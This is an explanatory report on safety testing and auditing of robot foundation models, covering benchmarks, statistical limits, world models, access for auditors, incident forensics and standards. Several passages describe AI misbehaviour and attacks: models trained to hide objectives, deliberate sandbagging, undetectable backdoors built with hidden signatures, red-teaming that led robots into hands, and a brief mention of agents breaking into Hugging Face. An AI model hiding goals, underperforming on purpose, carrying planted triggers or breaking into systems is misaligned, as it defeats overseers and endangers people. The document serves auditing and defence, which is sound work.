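*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety limits to two existing simulators without changing the tasks. A run was unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, pushed a nearby object more than 5 millimetres or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. In one simulator, LIBERO, fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the other, which simulates kitchens, 38% to 56% of the successful runs were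 unsafe, depending on the model.

Many of these violations would hurt nobody, since the scenes contained no people and nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as a violation. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a limit, so the task itself may be the problem. The gap between success and safety is still useful to know. The best model in the kitchens completed 82% of its runs and another completed 43%, but about half of each model's runs were safe. In a small trial on a real SO-101 arm, 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

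Mobile robots have a similar problem. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested six navigation models in a simulator that let them slide along obstacles, and 38.5% to 56.8% of the runs that reached their destination included a collision. When a collision stopped the robot instead, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points.

Failed runs need to be checked for safety as well as successful ones, because a success rate counts harmless and dangerous failures together. Across four models in *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), 6% to 12% of runs were successful but unsafe, and another 15% to 37% were unsafe failures. The small robot model Octo failed all 68 simulated scenarios in *ROBOGATE* (2026), but 54 of those failures were missed grasps and 14 were collisions. *PhAIL* (2026), which used real robots, reports the categories separately. Safety stops ended between 0% and 12.2% of runs, depending on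 the model, and the model with no safety stops dropped objects most often.

A deployer should decide what counts as dangerous before testing, and measure it with suitable equipment. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, excessive force typically lasted no more than a fifth of a second, which a person watching the robot could easily miss.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a robot has a probability p of failing dangerously in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

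(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for that purpose.

*Physical AI* applies the rule to robots. After 20 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%. A thousand trials without a failure would lower it to 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. It does not mean that this robot has a 95% chance of being below the limit. It also does not determine what failure rate is acceptable, which *CORE-RL* (2026) treats as a separate choice from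 the confidence level.

A single dangerous failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A deployer that discards the failed trial, or starts again until it gets a series with no failures, can no longer use the formula.

Fifty trials in one afternoon with the same pan under the same lamp also provide less evidence than fifty independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) points out that each job in a continuous run depends on the state in which earlier jobs left the workspace, so treating the jobs as independent understates the uncertainty. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects the robot tried, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), so a hundred attempts with one oven glove count as only one.

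### A test of 300,000 hours

The rule also works for hours of operation. A warehouse company that wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its robots have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours needs about 300,000 hours without one. With 100 robots working 16 hours a day, it collects 1,600 hours a day and finishes in 188 days. At the limit of one failure per 100,000 hours, the 100 robots would still have nearly six dangerous failures a year.

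Twenty similar companies, each with 100 robots running the same model, could together collect 300,000 hours in about nine days. They would all have to use the same version of the model, define a dangerous failure the same way, report every such failure, and run their robots in comparable conditions. A robot that works at night in an empty building adds hours to the total but hardly tests whether the model is safe around people.

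Pooling makes the test shorter, which is a weakness if failures depend on the date. Suppose a shared trigger, such as low winter sun, occurs on 1 day in 100 and makes a fifth of the robots fail. Each robot then fails about once in 8,000 hours, more than twelve times the target rate. The pooled test would have a 91% chance of finishing without a failure, because the trigger would probably not occur in nine days. The chance would be 15% for one company testing for 188 days. Both figures are above the rule's 5% limit, because the rule assumes that robots fail independently, and robots that share a trigger don't.

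A monthly update replaces the model, so the count of hours has to start again each month. In 30 days, one company collects 48,000 hours, enough to show only that there is less than one dangerous failure per 16,000 hours. The pool could finish its test in the first nine days of each month, but its robots would work without that evidence until then.

Evidence about the old version would still apply if the supplier could show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. A higher success rate does not show this. NVIDIA reported that GR00T N1.7 improved on N1.6 in four tests of task performance, by up to 61%. In Fan and colleagues' tests on LIBERO, which was not one of those four, the share of safe runs fell from 78.4% for N1.6 to 72.0% for N1.7. Both models had been further trained for LIBERO, and differences in that training may account for some of the drop.

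### Comparing models on real robots

Most deployers cannot run enough trials to compare several models, so they have to rely partly on shared tests. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one run across seven universities that all had the same type of Franka robot arm. An evaluator chose a task, ran two models on it without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The 612 comparisons ranked seven models more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per model. The researchers measured accuracy against a ranking based on 4,284 runs, in which they tried every model on every task.

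RoboArena runs the models on remote servers, so a supplier can take part without handing over its weights. A specially trained evaluator tries each new model first and is ready to intervene if the model might damage the robot. This check can keep out an obviously dangerous model, but it doesn't measure how often the models that pass are dangerous.

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in offices, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. They made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026, with up to 30 full-time operators. Without training for the specific task, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Separately, they trained five VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then tested them in 25 trials per task. The table shows the average success rates of two of these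 models.

| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a small arm | 82% | 78% |
| Franka arm | 42% | 84% |
| YAM, a two-armed robot | 20% | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | 0% |

A deployer who relies on somebody else's ranking could easily choose the wrong model. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs before the extra training and first after it. The tasks differed between the robots and between the two parts of the study, so the tasks, as well as the robot's body, could explain the differences in ranking.

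The operators stopped testing GR00T N1.7 on the microwave task after nine trials because it was unsafe to continue, and they stopped another model on the drawer task after one trial. Nguyen and colleagues scored the remaining trials as zero and marked both cases in their results, but in the averages a movement dangerous enough to end the test counts the same as a harmless miss.

Many robot tests are too small to measure even success rates reliably. *RoboDojo* (2026) gives each model 180 real trials across 18 tasks, an average of ten per task. Ten trials without a failure would only show that the model's failure rate on that task is below 26%. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that about 100 trials are needed to estimate one success rate to within 10 points. With 20 trials per model, an 18-point lead still leaves more than a 10% chance that the apparent winner is the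 worse model. The survey also criticises RoboArena for publishing no confidence intervals.

### Simulators and learned world models

Simulators allow many more trials, and nobody gets hurt. With *PolaRiS* (2025), a user scans a real room, its objects and the robot, then assembles the scans into a simulated copy for testing. Simulators still get some physics wrong. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief, hard impacts, which are among the most important events to measure in a safety test.

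A deployer can combine real and simulated tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a few real trials and many simulated ones to calculate valid limits on a robot's average performance. The number of real trials still limits what a deployer can learn about rare dangers. If the simulator cannot reproduce a fault, more simulated runs will not reveal it, and after n real trials without the fault, it could still occur at a rate of up to 3/n.

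A learned world model replaces the simulator's equations with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each movement. Researchers usually test such a model by comparing its predicted success rates for several robot models with the actual rates. *RoboWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *PlayWorld* (2026) found close agreement with real robots. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with an ordinary simulator and found much less agreement.

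| Study | Robot models compared | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | RoboArena's rankings | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 real sessions each | 0.98 |
| *PlayWorld* | 18 | 20 real trials each | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 50 runs per task in a simulator | 0.60 for the best world model |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation for each task separately, which is a harder test. Repeating the runs in the ordinary simulator gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance alone does not explain their low figure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used an easier test, in which the world model received the movements the robot had actually made and only had to predict their results.

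Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. A world model that added 20 percentage points to every success rate would still have a perfect correlation. The errors also go in both directions, so a deployer can't apply a standard correction. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, although the comparison used only five real runs for each task and model. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that an earlier type of world model sometimes showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Google DeepMind's version, described below, underestimated success. Predictions may also fail to match real results for a robot model that behaves unlike those in the comparison, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes.

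The most worrying result for safety is that world models are poor at predicting the point at which a robot starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues tested them on pairs of similar scenes where a robot model's success rate differed sharply, and 95% of the predictions understated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate measured in the simulator from 100% to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

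### Searching for dangerous scenes

A tester can look for situations in which a robot fails instead of sampling ordinary ones. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) automates the search for instructions that cause failures. A vision-language model writes a varied set of instructions, the robot model tries them, and the ones that caused failures become examples for the next round. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) points out that these tests took place only in simulation.

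In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google's video model, Veo, to search for dangerous scenes. They first checked Veo's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of Google's robot model and five tasks on a two-armed robot. They then edited hazards into pictures of the workspace and let the robot model act in the predicted video. When they told it "Quick, grab the red block!", it moved the gripper into a person's hand. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying inside. The robot behaved the same way when the researchers recreated these scenes with real props.

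The method has gaps. Each video lasted eight seconds, contact with small objects was often unrealistic, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Choromanski and colleagues give examples of confirmed dangers but no count of false alarms or missed dangers. A search like this also can't show how often a danger occurs, and the 3/n rule does not apply, because the tester chose the scenes for being difficult. If the search finds nothing, the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

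### What a small deployer can afford

A restaurant chain with five robots cannot run a world model or hire 30 operators, but it can carry out an acceptance test, a set of trials at its own site before the robot starts work. If each trial takes three minutes, including putting everything back, 60 trials of one task take three hours. A fault that occurs in at least 5% of trials has at least a 95% chance of appearing during those 60 trials.

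| Test | Who has to be involved | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks with the site's own objects, lighting and staff instructions | Deployer | Common faults and mistakes in the installation |
| Dummy hands in the robot's path, with a force gauge | Deployer, with the robot maker's advice on safe limits | Dangerous reactions to situations the deployer can foresee |
| Slow or broken network connection | Robot maker | Late movements and unsafe stops |
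| Old and new versions on the same recorded scenes | Robot maker, and the supplier if it hosts the model | Changes caused by an update |
| Scanned copy of the site, or a world model | Robot maker or supplier | Scenes worth trying on the real robot |

Installation faults are the easiest to find because they often affect a large share of trials. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) simulated a robot whose base was turned by 15 degrees. Four models succeeded in only 18 to 74 of 120 attempts. Measuring the error with six short movements and correcting for it raised this to 87 to 114. Two undocumented settings changed OpenVLA's success rate by 20 points. A supplier that tested its model on a correctly installed robot would not have seen either problem. The deployer could find both in a morning, but might need the robot maker to correct them.

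Rare accidents often happen because a robot fails regularly in a situation that seldom arises, and a tester can create that situation on purpose. The overall accident rate is hard to establish by testing, since few deployers will ever collect 300,000 hours on one version. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about life-critical software.

Suppose a cook reaches for the same pan as the robot about once in 1,000 hours. The restaurant stages this 300 times with a dummy hand, varying the glove, the pan and the lighting, and the robot never closes its gripper on the hand. By the 3/n rule, the robot would grip a cook's hand in fewer than 1% of such encounters, which is less than once in 100,000 hours. The test takes 15 hours. If the robot instead crushes the dummy hand in one encounter out of ten, the restaurant will almost certainly find out on the first day.

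This calculation covers only the hazard the restaurant thought of, and it depends on a good estimate of how often the situation arises. The model may also react differently to a dummy hand than to a real one. Staged trials would probably not reveal a planted fault with an unknown trigger, which is one reason to inspect the weights if the supplier allows it and to monitor the robot in use. But the trials are short enough to repeat before every monthly update, provided the supplier lets the restaurant keep running the old version until testing is finished.

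## What access to the model adds

A test with a dummy hand can show that a robot is dangerous, but not whether the fault came from the robot maker's recordings, the supplier's model or the backbone it is built on. To find that out, someone has to examine the model, and the supplier usually decides how closely they can do so.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the result depends on which inputs the auditor picks. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model to pass them. An auditor with the weights can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to make the model fail, which is much faster than guessing. Data, code and internal test results help the auditor trace a problem to a decision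 the developer made.

The table applies this argument to robot models. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as part of full access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts it at a middle level of access. Fine-tuning has its own row because Physical Intelligence sells it without handing over the weights.

| Access | Origin | Hidden behaviour | Failure conditions | Changes between versions |
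|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Can compare odd errors with a suspected ancestor's; cannot confirm descent | Can find it if a test happens to trigger it; cannot rule it out | Can measure failures in chosen scenes; cannot see their cause | Can compare outputs if both versions still run; cannot see changes the scenes miss |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Adds little | Can test whether a few demonstrations bring out or suppress a behaviour; cannot tell whether it is gone | Can test whether new recordings cure a failure; cannot tell what the original data lacked | Can fine-tune both versions on the same recordings; cannot locate the change |
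| Full weights | Can compare parameters with known models; cannot trace a model trained only on another's outputs | Can search for triggers efficiently; cannot prove there are none | Can find which parts of the image and model a failure depends on; cannot identify the training examples behind it | Can list every changed parameter; cannot always tell what the change does |
| Weights, training data, code and test records | Can follow the chain if the records are complete and genuine; cannot go past the supplier's own records | Can search the data for planted examples; cannot exclude every kind of tampering | Can find missing situations and retrain to check; cannot foresee every scene | Can link a change to new data, code or settings; cannot predict all its effects |

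A supplier can give an auditor access only to its own records. NVIDIA could show how it trained GR00T, but probably not the data that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-VL.

### Whether deeper access finds more

Experiments since 2024 support Casper and colleagues only in part. They used language models or small classifiers, not robots.

The clearest support comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes, and to hide this aim. Three teams that had the model and its training data discovered the aim, while a fourth that could only send queries did not. However, the training data explicitly described the grader's supposed preferences, which made the task easier for teams that could search the data, and four teams are too few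 for the result to be conclusive.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got a different result with 56 models, each with a hidden behaviour. Their auditor, a small AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation. A tool that generated many varied prompts raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools for querying the model, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%. A stronger auditor might make better use of the internal tools.

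Fine-tuning can also test whether a model is deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to identify which of five models were doing this. They classified one correctly at first, and two once they could train the models. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that had been deliberately underperforming. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

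*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) shows that the kind of access that matters most depends on the question. Auditors gained more from extra queries and computing power than from internal access when estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. But they needed internal access to detect whether a developer had secretly answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the model's final prediction, they did no better than chance at this task.

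Goyal and colleagues scored how well auditors detected lies by language models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's internal activity scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and the internal activity scored 0.98. On kinds of lie that the detector had not seen in training, even auditors with full access averaged only 0.67.

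A deployer that wants to know how often a robot drops boxes probably needs more trials rather than the model's weights. Access to the model's internals should matter more for finding out why the robot drops them, or whether the supplier is answering honestly.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

Some planted faults are provably impossible for any practical test to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the basic results for auditors who can only query the model and for those with full access to it.

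An attacker can use a digital signature to hide a change to the model from an auditor who only queries it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that software can check. The altered model checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. This works for any classifier, as long as the signature scheme is secure.

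An auditor with full access to the model might notice the added check, so the attacker needs a subtler method. The attacker trains the model correctly on the agreed data but plants a hidden pattern in the supposedly random numbers used in training. Even with the training data, spotting the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient method can solve. The 2022 proofs for full access cover only two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deeper networks.

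The theorems concern faults that somebody has designed to be hidden, so testing can still find others. For example, a model that grips gloved hands because of a gap in its training data will do so whenever a tester presents a glove. Nobody appears to have proved that a planted fault can be made undetectable in a complete VLA. A signature hidden in the last digits of pixel values would also be hard to deliver through a real camera, because camera noise changes those digits, so the attacker might need to control the image feed. After a planted fault causes an accident, the logs may contain an input that triggers it.

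Because of the theorems, an auditor cannot certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has no planted fault. Further training does not reliably remove such a fault, because the signature-based fault can survive it.

It is sometimes possible to remove a fault without finding it, much as washing removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks for

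(x + u) + (y − u)

The program never receives the original pair, so an error planted there has no effect. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. Choosing a robot's movements from camera images follows no known pattern like this, so the method cannot yet clean a VLA.

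### Looking inside robot models

Only a handful of studies examine the internal workings of VLAs, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). In one of them, VLA-Trace (described earlier), Shi and colleagues also looked for where π0.5 and OpenVLA were most vulnerable. In π0.5, blocking the image at one depth in the network cut the success rate on a set of long tasks from about 94% to 4%. OpenVLA's weak points were spread over more layers.

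Shi and colleagues then painted over parts of the camera image. Painting over the target object lowered π0.5's success rate by about 76 percentage points. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 48 points when the object was painted over and by 69 when the robot's own arm was. An investigator might therefore first check the view of the object if π0.5 failed, and the view of the arm if OpenVLA failed. But Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures they caused by blocking part of a model with failures that arise naturally. VLA-Trace helps explain what the models depend on, but it did not predict when a robot would fail.

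Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, came closer to explaining failures. They hid the target object and measured how much each layer's activity changed:

object awareness = ‖h_masked − h_original‖ / ‖h_original‖

Here h is the layer's internal activity, written as a list of numbers. In π0.5 the measure rose through the early and middle layers and fell in the late ones, so information about the object seemed to fade just before the model chose a movement. Carrying some of the earlier layers' updates forward, without retraining, raised average success by 4.0 points across the main experiments. This suggests that the fading causes some failures, though most failures remained. π0.5's success rate rose from 7% to 19% on one group of tasks and fell slightly on three others.

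Other researchers predict failures without explaining them. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that turns a VLA's internal activity into a single score for the likelihood of failure, and that also works on tasks it was not trained on. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the model's current activity h lies from its activity on the fine-tuning data, using a standard statistical distance:

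D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average activity on those data and Σ describes how it normally varies. It also checks whether successive sets of planned movements agree where they overlap. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) cites earlier work by Mahato and Ren, who found signs of imminent failure inside OpenVLA when the camera images differed from those in training.

These detectors predict task failures rather than movements that will injure someone. They also need access to the model's internal activity, which a customer using hosted inference normally can't see.

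*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) aims to both predict and explain failures by splitting the model's internal activity into features that each respond, ideally, to one recognisable concept. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that these features are hard to compare across models because researchers learn them separately for each one. An auditor who had found a feature for "hand" in one supplier's model could not simply look it up in another's.

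### Tracing a model's ancestry

When documentation is incomplete, an auditor can start with the model's architecture. NVIDIA lists 2,438,696,960 parameters for Cosmos-Reason2-2B. An unidentified model with the same parameter count and arrangement of layers probably has the same design, but its developer could have copied the design and trained the model from scratch.

Comparing the parameters themselves can distinguish a copied design from copied weights. The auditor lists the parameters of the same layer in both models, as a and b, and calculates

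similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two independently trained models would normally score within about 0.002 of zero on a layer with a million parameters that average about zero. A copy would still score about 0.995 if fine-tuning had shifted each parameter by a tenth of its size in a random direction. The image and language parts are the best ones to compare, because in the experiments with planted faults they changed far less during fine-tuning than the parts that produce movement.

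A developer can disguise a copy by reordering the units within a layer without changing the model's behaviour. The auditor therefore has to match up the units before comparing the models. A high similarity score does not show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) mentions "model-DNA" fingerprinting as another way to support a claim that one model derives from another. If a developer trained a new model only on the outputs of an old one, comparing their weights will probably reveal nothing.

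An auditor who can only query a model can still test it for weaknesses inherited from its backbone. In the patch experiments described earlier, OpenVLA shared a weakness with its backbone, but π0.5 hardly did. A shared weakness therefore suggests that two models are related, but the absence of one does not show that they are unrelated.

### A crushed hand in a parcel depot

Suppose a two-armed robot in a parcel depot near Liège closes its gripper on a worker's hand and breaks two fingers. A Belgian company built the robot. A supplier in Seoul hosts the model that controls it and fine-tuned that model on the Belgian company's recordings. Five weeks before the accident, the supplier switched to a new base model and fine-tuned that one on the same recordings.

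The investigators should first save whatever will disappear soonest, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend. In the depot this means the contents of the robot's memory, then the camera images, joint positions, instructions, commands and network delays, all with timestamps. On the same day they should ask the supplier to keep the model's exact weights and settings, and the software that prepares the images. If the supplier updates the model first, the version that caused the accident may no longer exist.

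A version number from the supplier is weak evidence, because the investigators can't check it. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, is better. If the supplier had logged one with every set of commands, the investigators could confirm that the preserved file matched the log. They would still have to trust that the server had run that file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still lacks a verifiable link between an observed behaviour and the version that produced it.

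The investigators can then test each layer separately.

| Step | Invented result | What it shows | Is the supplier needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the logged commands with the gripper's sensors | The gripper obeyed an order to close | The controller and motors did not start the movement | No, if the robot stored the commands |
| Replay the scene in the same version | 140 of 200 replays close on the hand | The model regularly makes this mistake in this scene | Yes |
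| Go back to the old base model, fine-tuned on the same recordings | 4 of 200 | The mistake is rare without the new base model | Yes |
| Keep the new base model, but add recordings that show hands | 6 of 200 | Better recordings would have prevented most of the mistakes | Yes, through its fine-tuning service |
| Send the logged commands to the robot with weaker motor settings and a dummy hand | The force falls from 180 to 95 newtons | The robot maker's settings made the injury worse | No |
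| Send them to a second robot of the same type with the original settings | The same force | The first robot was not a faulty unit | No |
| Put a dummy hand in front of four other makers' robots that use the new base model | Two close on it | The fault is not confined to the Belgian robot | Yes, to identify the robots |

The replay has to run many times because a model like π0.7 starts each set of movements from random numbers, and a single run could miss the mistake. Each replay also covers only the next second or so, because after that a different movement would have changed what the cameras saw.

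Either change alone, restoring the old base model or adding recordings of hands, nearly removes the fault, so the accident probably needed both the new base model and the gap in the recordings. Investigators who tested only the first change would have blamed the supplier, and those who tested only the second would have blamed the robot maker. The results of fine-tuning vary by chance, so the investigators should repeat it several times before trusting the difference between 140 and 4.

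The base model may still be at fault even though two robots ignored the dummy hand, because their makers may have used other camera positions or recorded more hands. The investigators should also test a robot that runs an unrelated model. If that robot also closes on the hand, the scene may be hard for any model.

If the supplier refused to help at all, the investigators could still establish that the gripper had acted on a command from the model and that the motor settings had made the injury worse, but not why the model issued the command. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the affected party to get. A court might eventually order disclosure, but by then the supplier may have deleted that version of the model. Their procedure has not yet been tested on a body of real investigations.

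### Trade secrets, security and inspection

Suppliers have good reasons to refuse access. A competitor that obtained the weights could copy years of work, and an attacker could use them to design inputs that make robots fail. Logs from other customers may show the insides of homes and factories. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But withholding the weights does not remove the risk because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, outsiders can also use queries to extract training data or train an imitation.

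Casper and colleagues describe ways to inspect a model without letting it leave the supplier. An auditor could send analysis programs to the supplier's servers and receive only the results, though some results might reveal enough to reconstruct the parameters. Or the auditor could work in a secure room at the supplier's offices, as nuclear inspectors do on site. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would apply, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be less of a risk than the supplier's own employees, because competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

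Being on site is not enough if the supplier sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders' access to the most advanced models still depends on what the developer chooses to allow. A Belgian accident investigator would probably have even less influence over a company in Seoul than these researchers had over OpenAI.

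Escrow could prevent old versions of the model from being lost. The supplier would deposit each version with a neutral company, which would release it only under agreed conditions, such as a serious injury or the supplier's bankruptcy. A model with 5 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 10 gigabytes, so ten years of monthly versions would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The deposit would also have to include the software and settings needed to run the model, and each customer's fine-tuned version. The escrow company could attract thieves, but encrypting the files and giving part of the key to someone else would reduce that risk.

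Few robot makers have the skills to examine a model's weights. For most accidents, it would be more useful to them if the supplier promised to keep old versions of the model and replay recorded scenes under an independent auditor's supervision. Replays would reveal little more than the supplier's ordinary service does, so suppliers have a much weaker case for refusing them than for refusing to hand over weights or training data.

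## Safeguards outside the model

A robot maker that cannot inspect its model can still restrict what the model's commands do. Factories have long done this with presses and robot arms. A separate safety controller with its own sensors stops the machine when someone comes too close, regardless of the main program's commands. The same arrangement can work with a robot foundation model, because the controller does not rely on information about how the model generates movements.

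### One movement through a safety controller

Suppose the model in the Stuttgart kitchen robot proposes to swing the arm across the counter at 1 metre per second. The controller first calculates where the arm would go and rejects any target outside a permitted workspace. It then compares the arm's measured speed with a limit, while a scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The robot has to be able to stop before that person could reach it, which requires a distance of at least

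D = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + m

where v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the controller takes to react, t_s the time the robot takes to stop, d_s the distance it covers while stopping, and m a margin for measurement errors. A 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, ISO/TS 15066, contains a fuller version. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the controller reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, and the margin is 20 centimetres, D is about 1.1 metres. If the controller slows the arm to 0.25 metres per second and it then stops in 0.1 seconds, D falls to about 0.56 metres.

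A cook who shares a counter with the robot will often be closer than that, so a kitchen robot has to rely mainly on a force limit. If sensors detect that the arm or gripper is pressing too hard, the controller stops the motors. The 2016 specification allowed up to 140 newtons on a clamped hand. The gripper in the parcel depot near Liège pressed with 180 newtons, so a limit of 140 would have stopped it before it reached that force.

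Engineers can make such a controller far more dependable than the model. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that protective stops and speed limits must by default meet "performance level d", meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can justify that figure because they know how often the parts fail and can duplicate the important ones. Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day could still have up to 58 such failures a year. But a failed controller leads to injury only if the model also makes a dangerous mistake before someone notices the fault.

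Joint failures are rare only if the two are independent. If the controller uses the same vision model to find people, both will miss the same people. If the model supplier's updates can also change the force limit, one bad update can disable both. People may also switch off a safeguard that gets in the way of production, as happened with the light curtain on the press in Memphis.

### Harm that a limit or a stop cannot prevent

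None of the four checks would stop a hospital robot from bringing a patient the wrong tablets, because it can do so slowly, gently and inside its permitted workspace. A barcode scanner would help more, if the robot kept the drawer locked until the packet matched the patient's wristband. A force limit also gives little protection against a knife, because a sharp edge concentrates a small force on a tiny area. Robot safety standards set separate pressure limits for this reason, but a kitchen knife can't meet them and still cut.

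Stopping a robot can cause harm. A gripper that freezes may keep a hand trapped, while one that opens may drop a pan of hot oil. According to IBF Solutions, the new industrial standards add a "normal stop" for routine use, such as at the end of a shift, and this stop should not accidentally release the load. An emergency stop may leave the robot less time to put down what it is holding.

A humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The robot could crouch or sit down before the power is cut, but the stop would then depend on the balancing software, which is far more complicated than a relay. If that software has failed, the only reliable protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

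### Robot safety standards

The standards divide robots by where they work and what they do, so the same model could run in machines under three different standards.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in February 2025; harmonised in the EU on 7 September 2026 | Consumer, service, medical and healthcare robots |
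| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 | Industrial and medical uses |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft under consultation in June 2026 | Robots outside industrial workplaces; robots that a person steers throughout |

The June entries are the latest that could be confirmed for the two drafts, and either may have advanced by December.

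ISO 10218 requires an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. It allows three ways of working near people: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and distance, and limiting power and force. Very weak robots are now a separate class with less demanding controls. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists new requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. Part 1, described in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because a gripper, a knife or a badly placed shelf can add dangers that the robot's manufacturer never saw. Part 2 covers these added dangers.

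The revision of ISO 13482 sets requirements for physical contact between people and service robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists it as the replacement for the 2014 edition, although Ingold says the standard was already updated in 2025. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, so approval has been slow.

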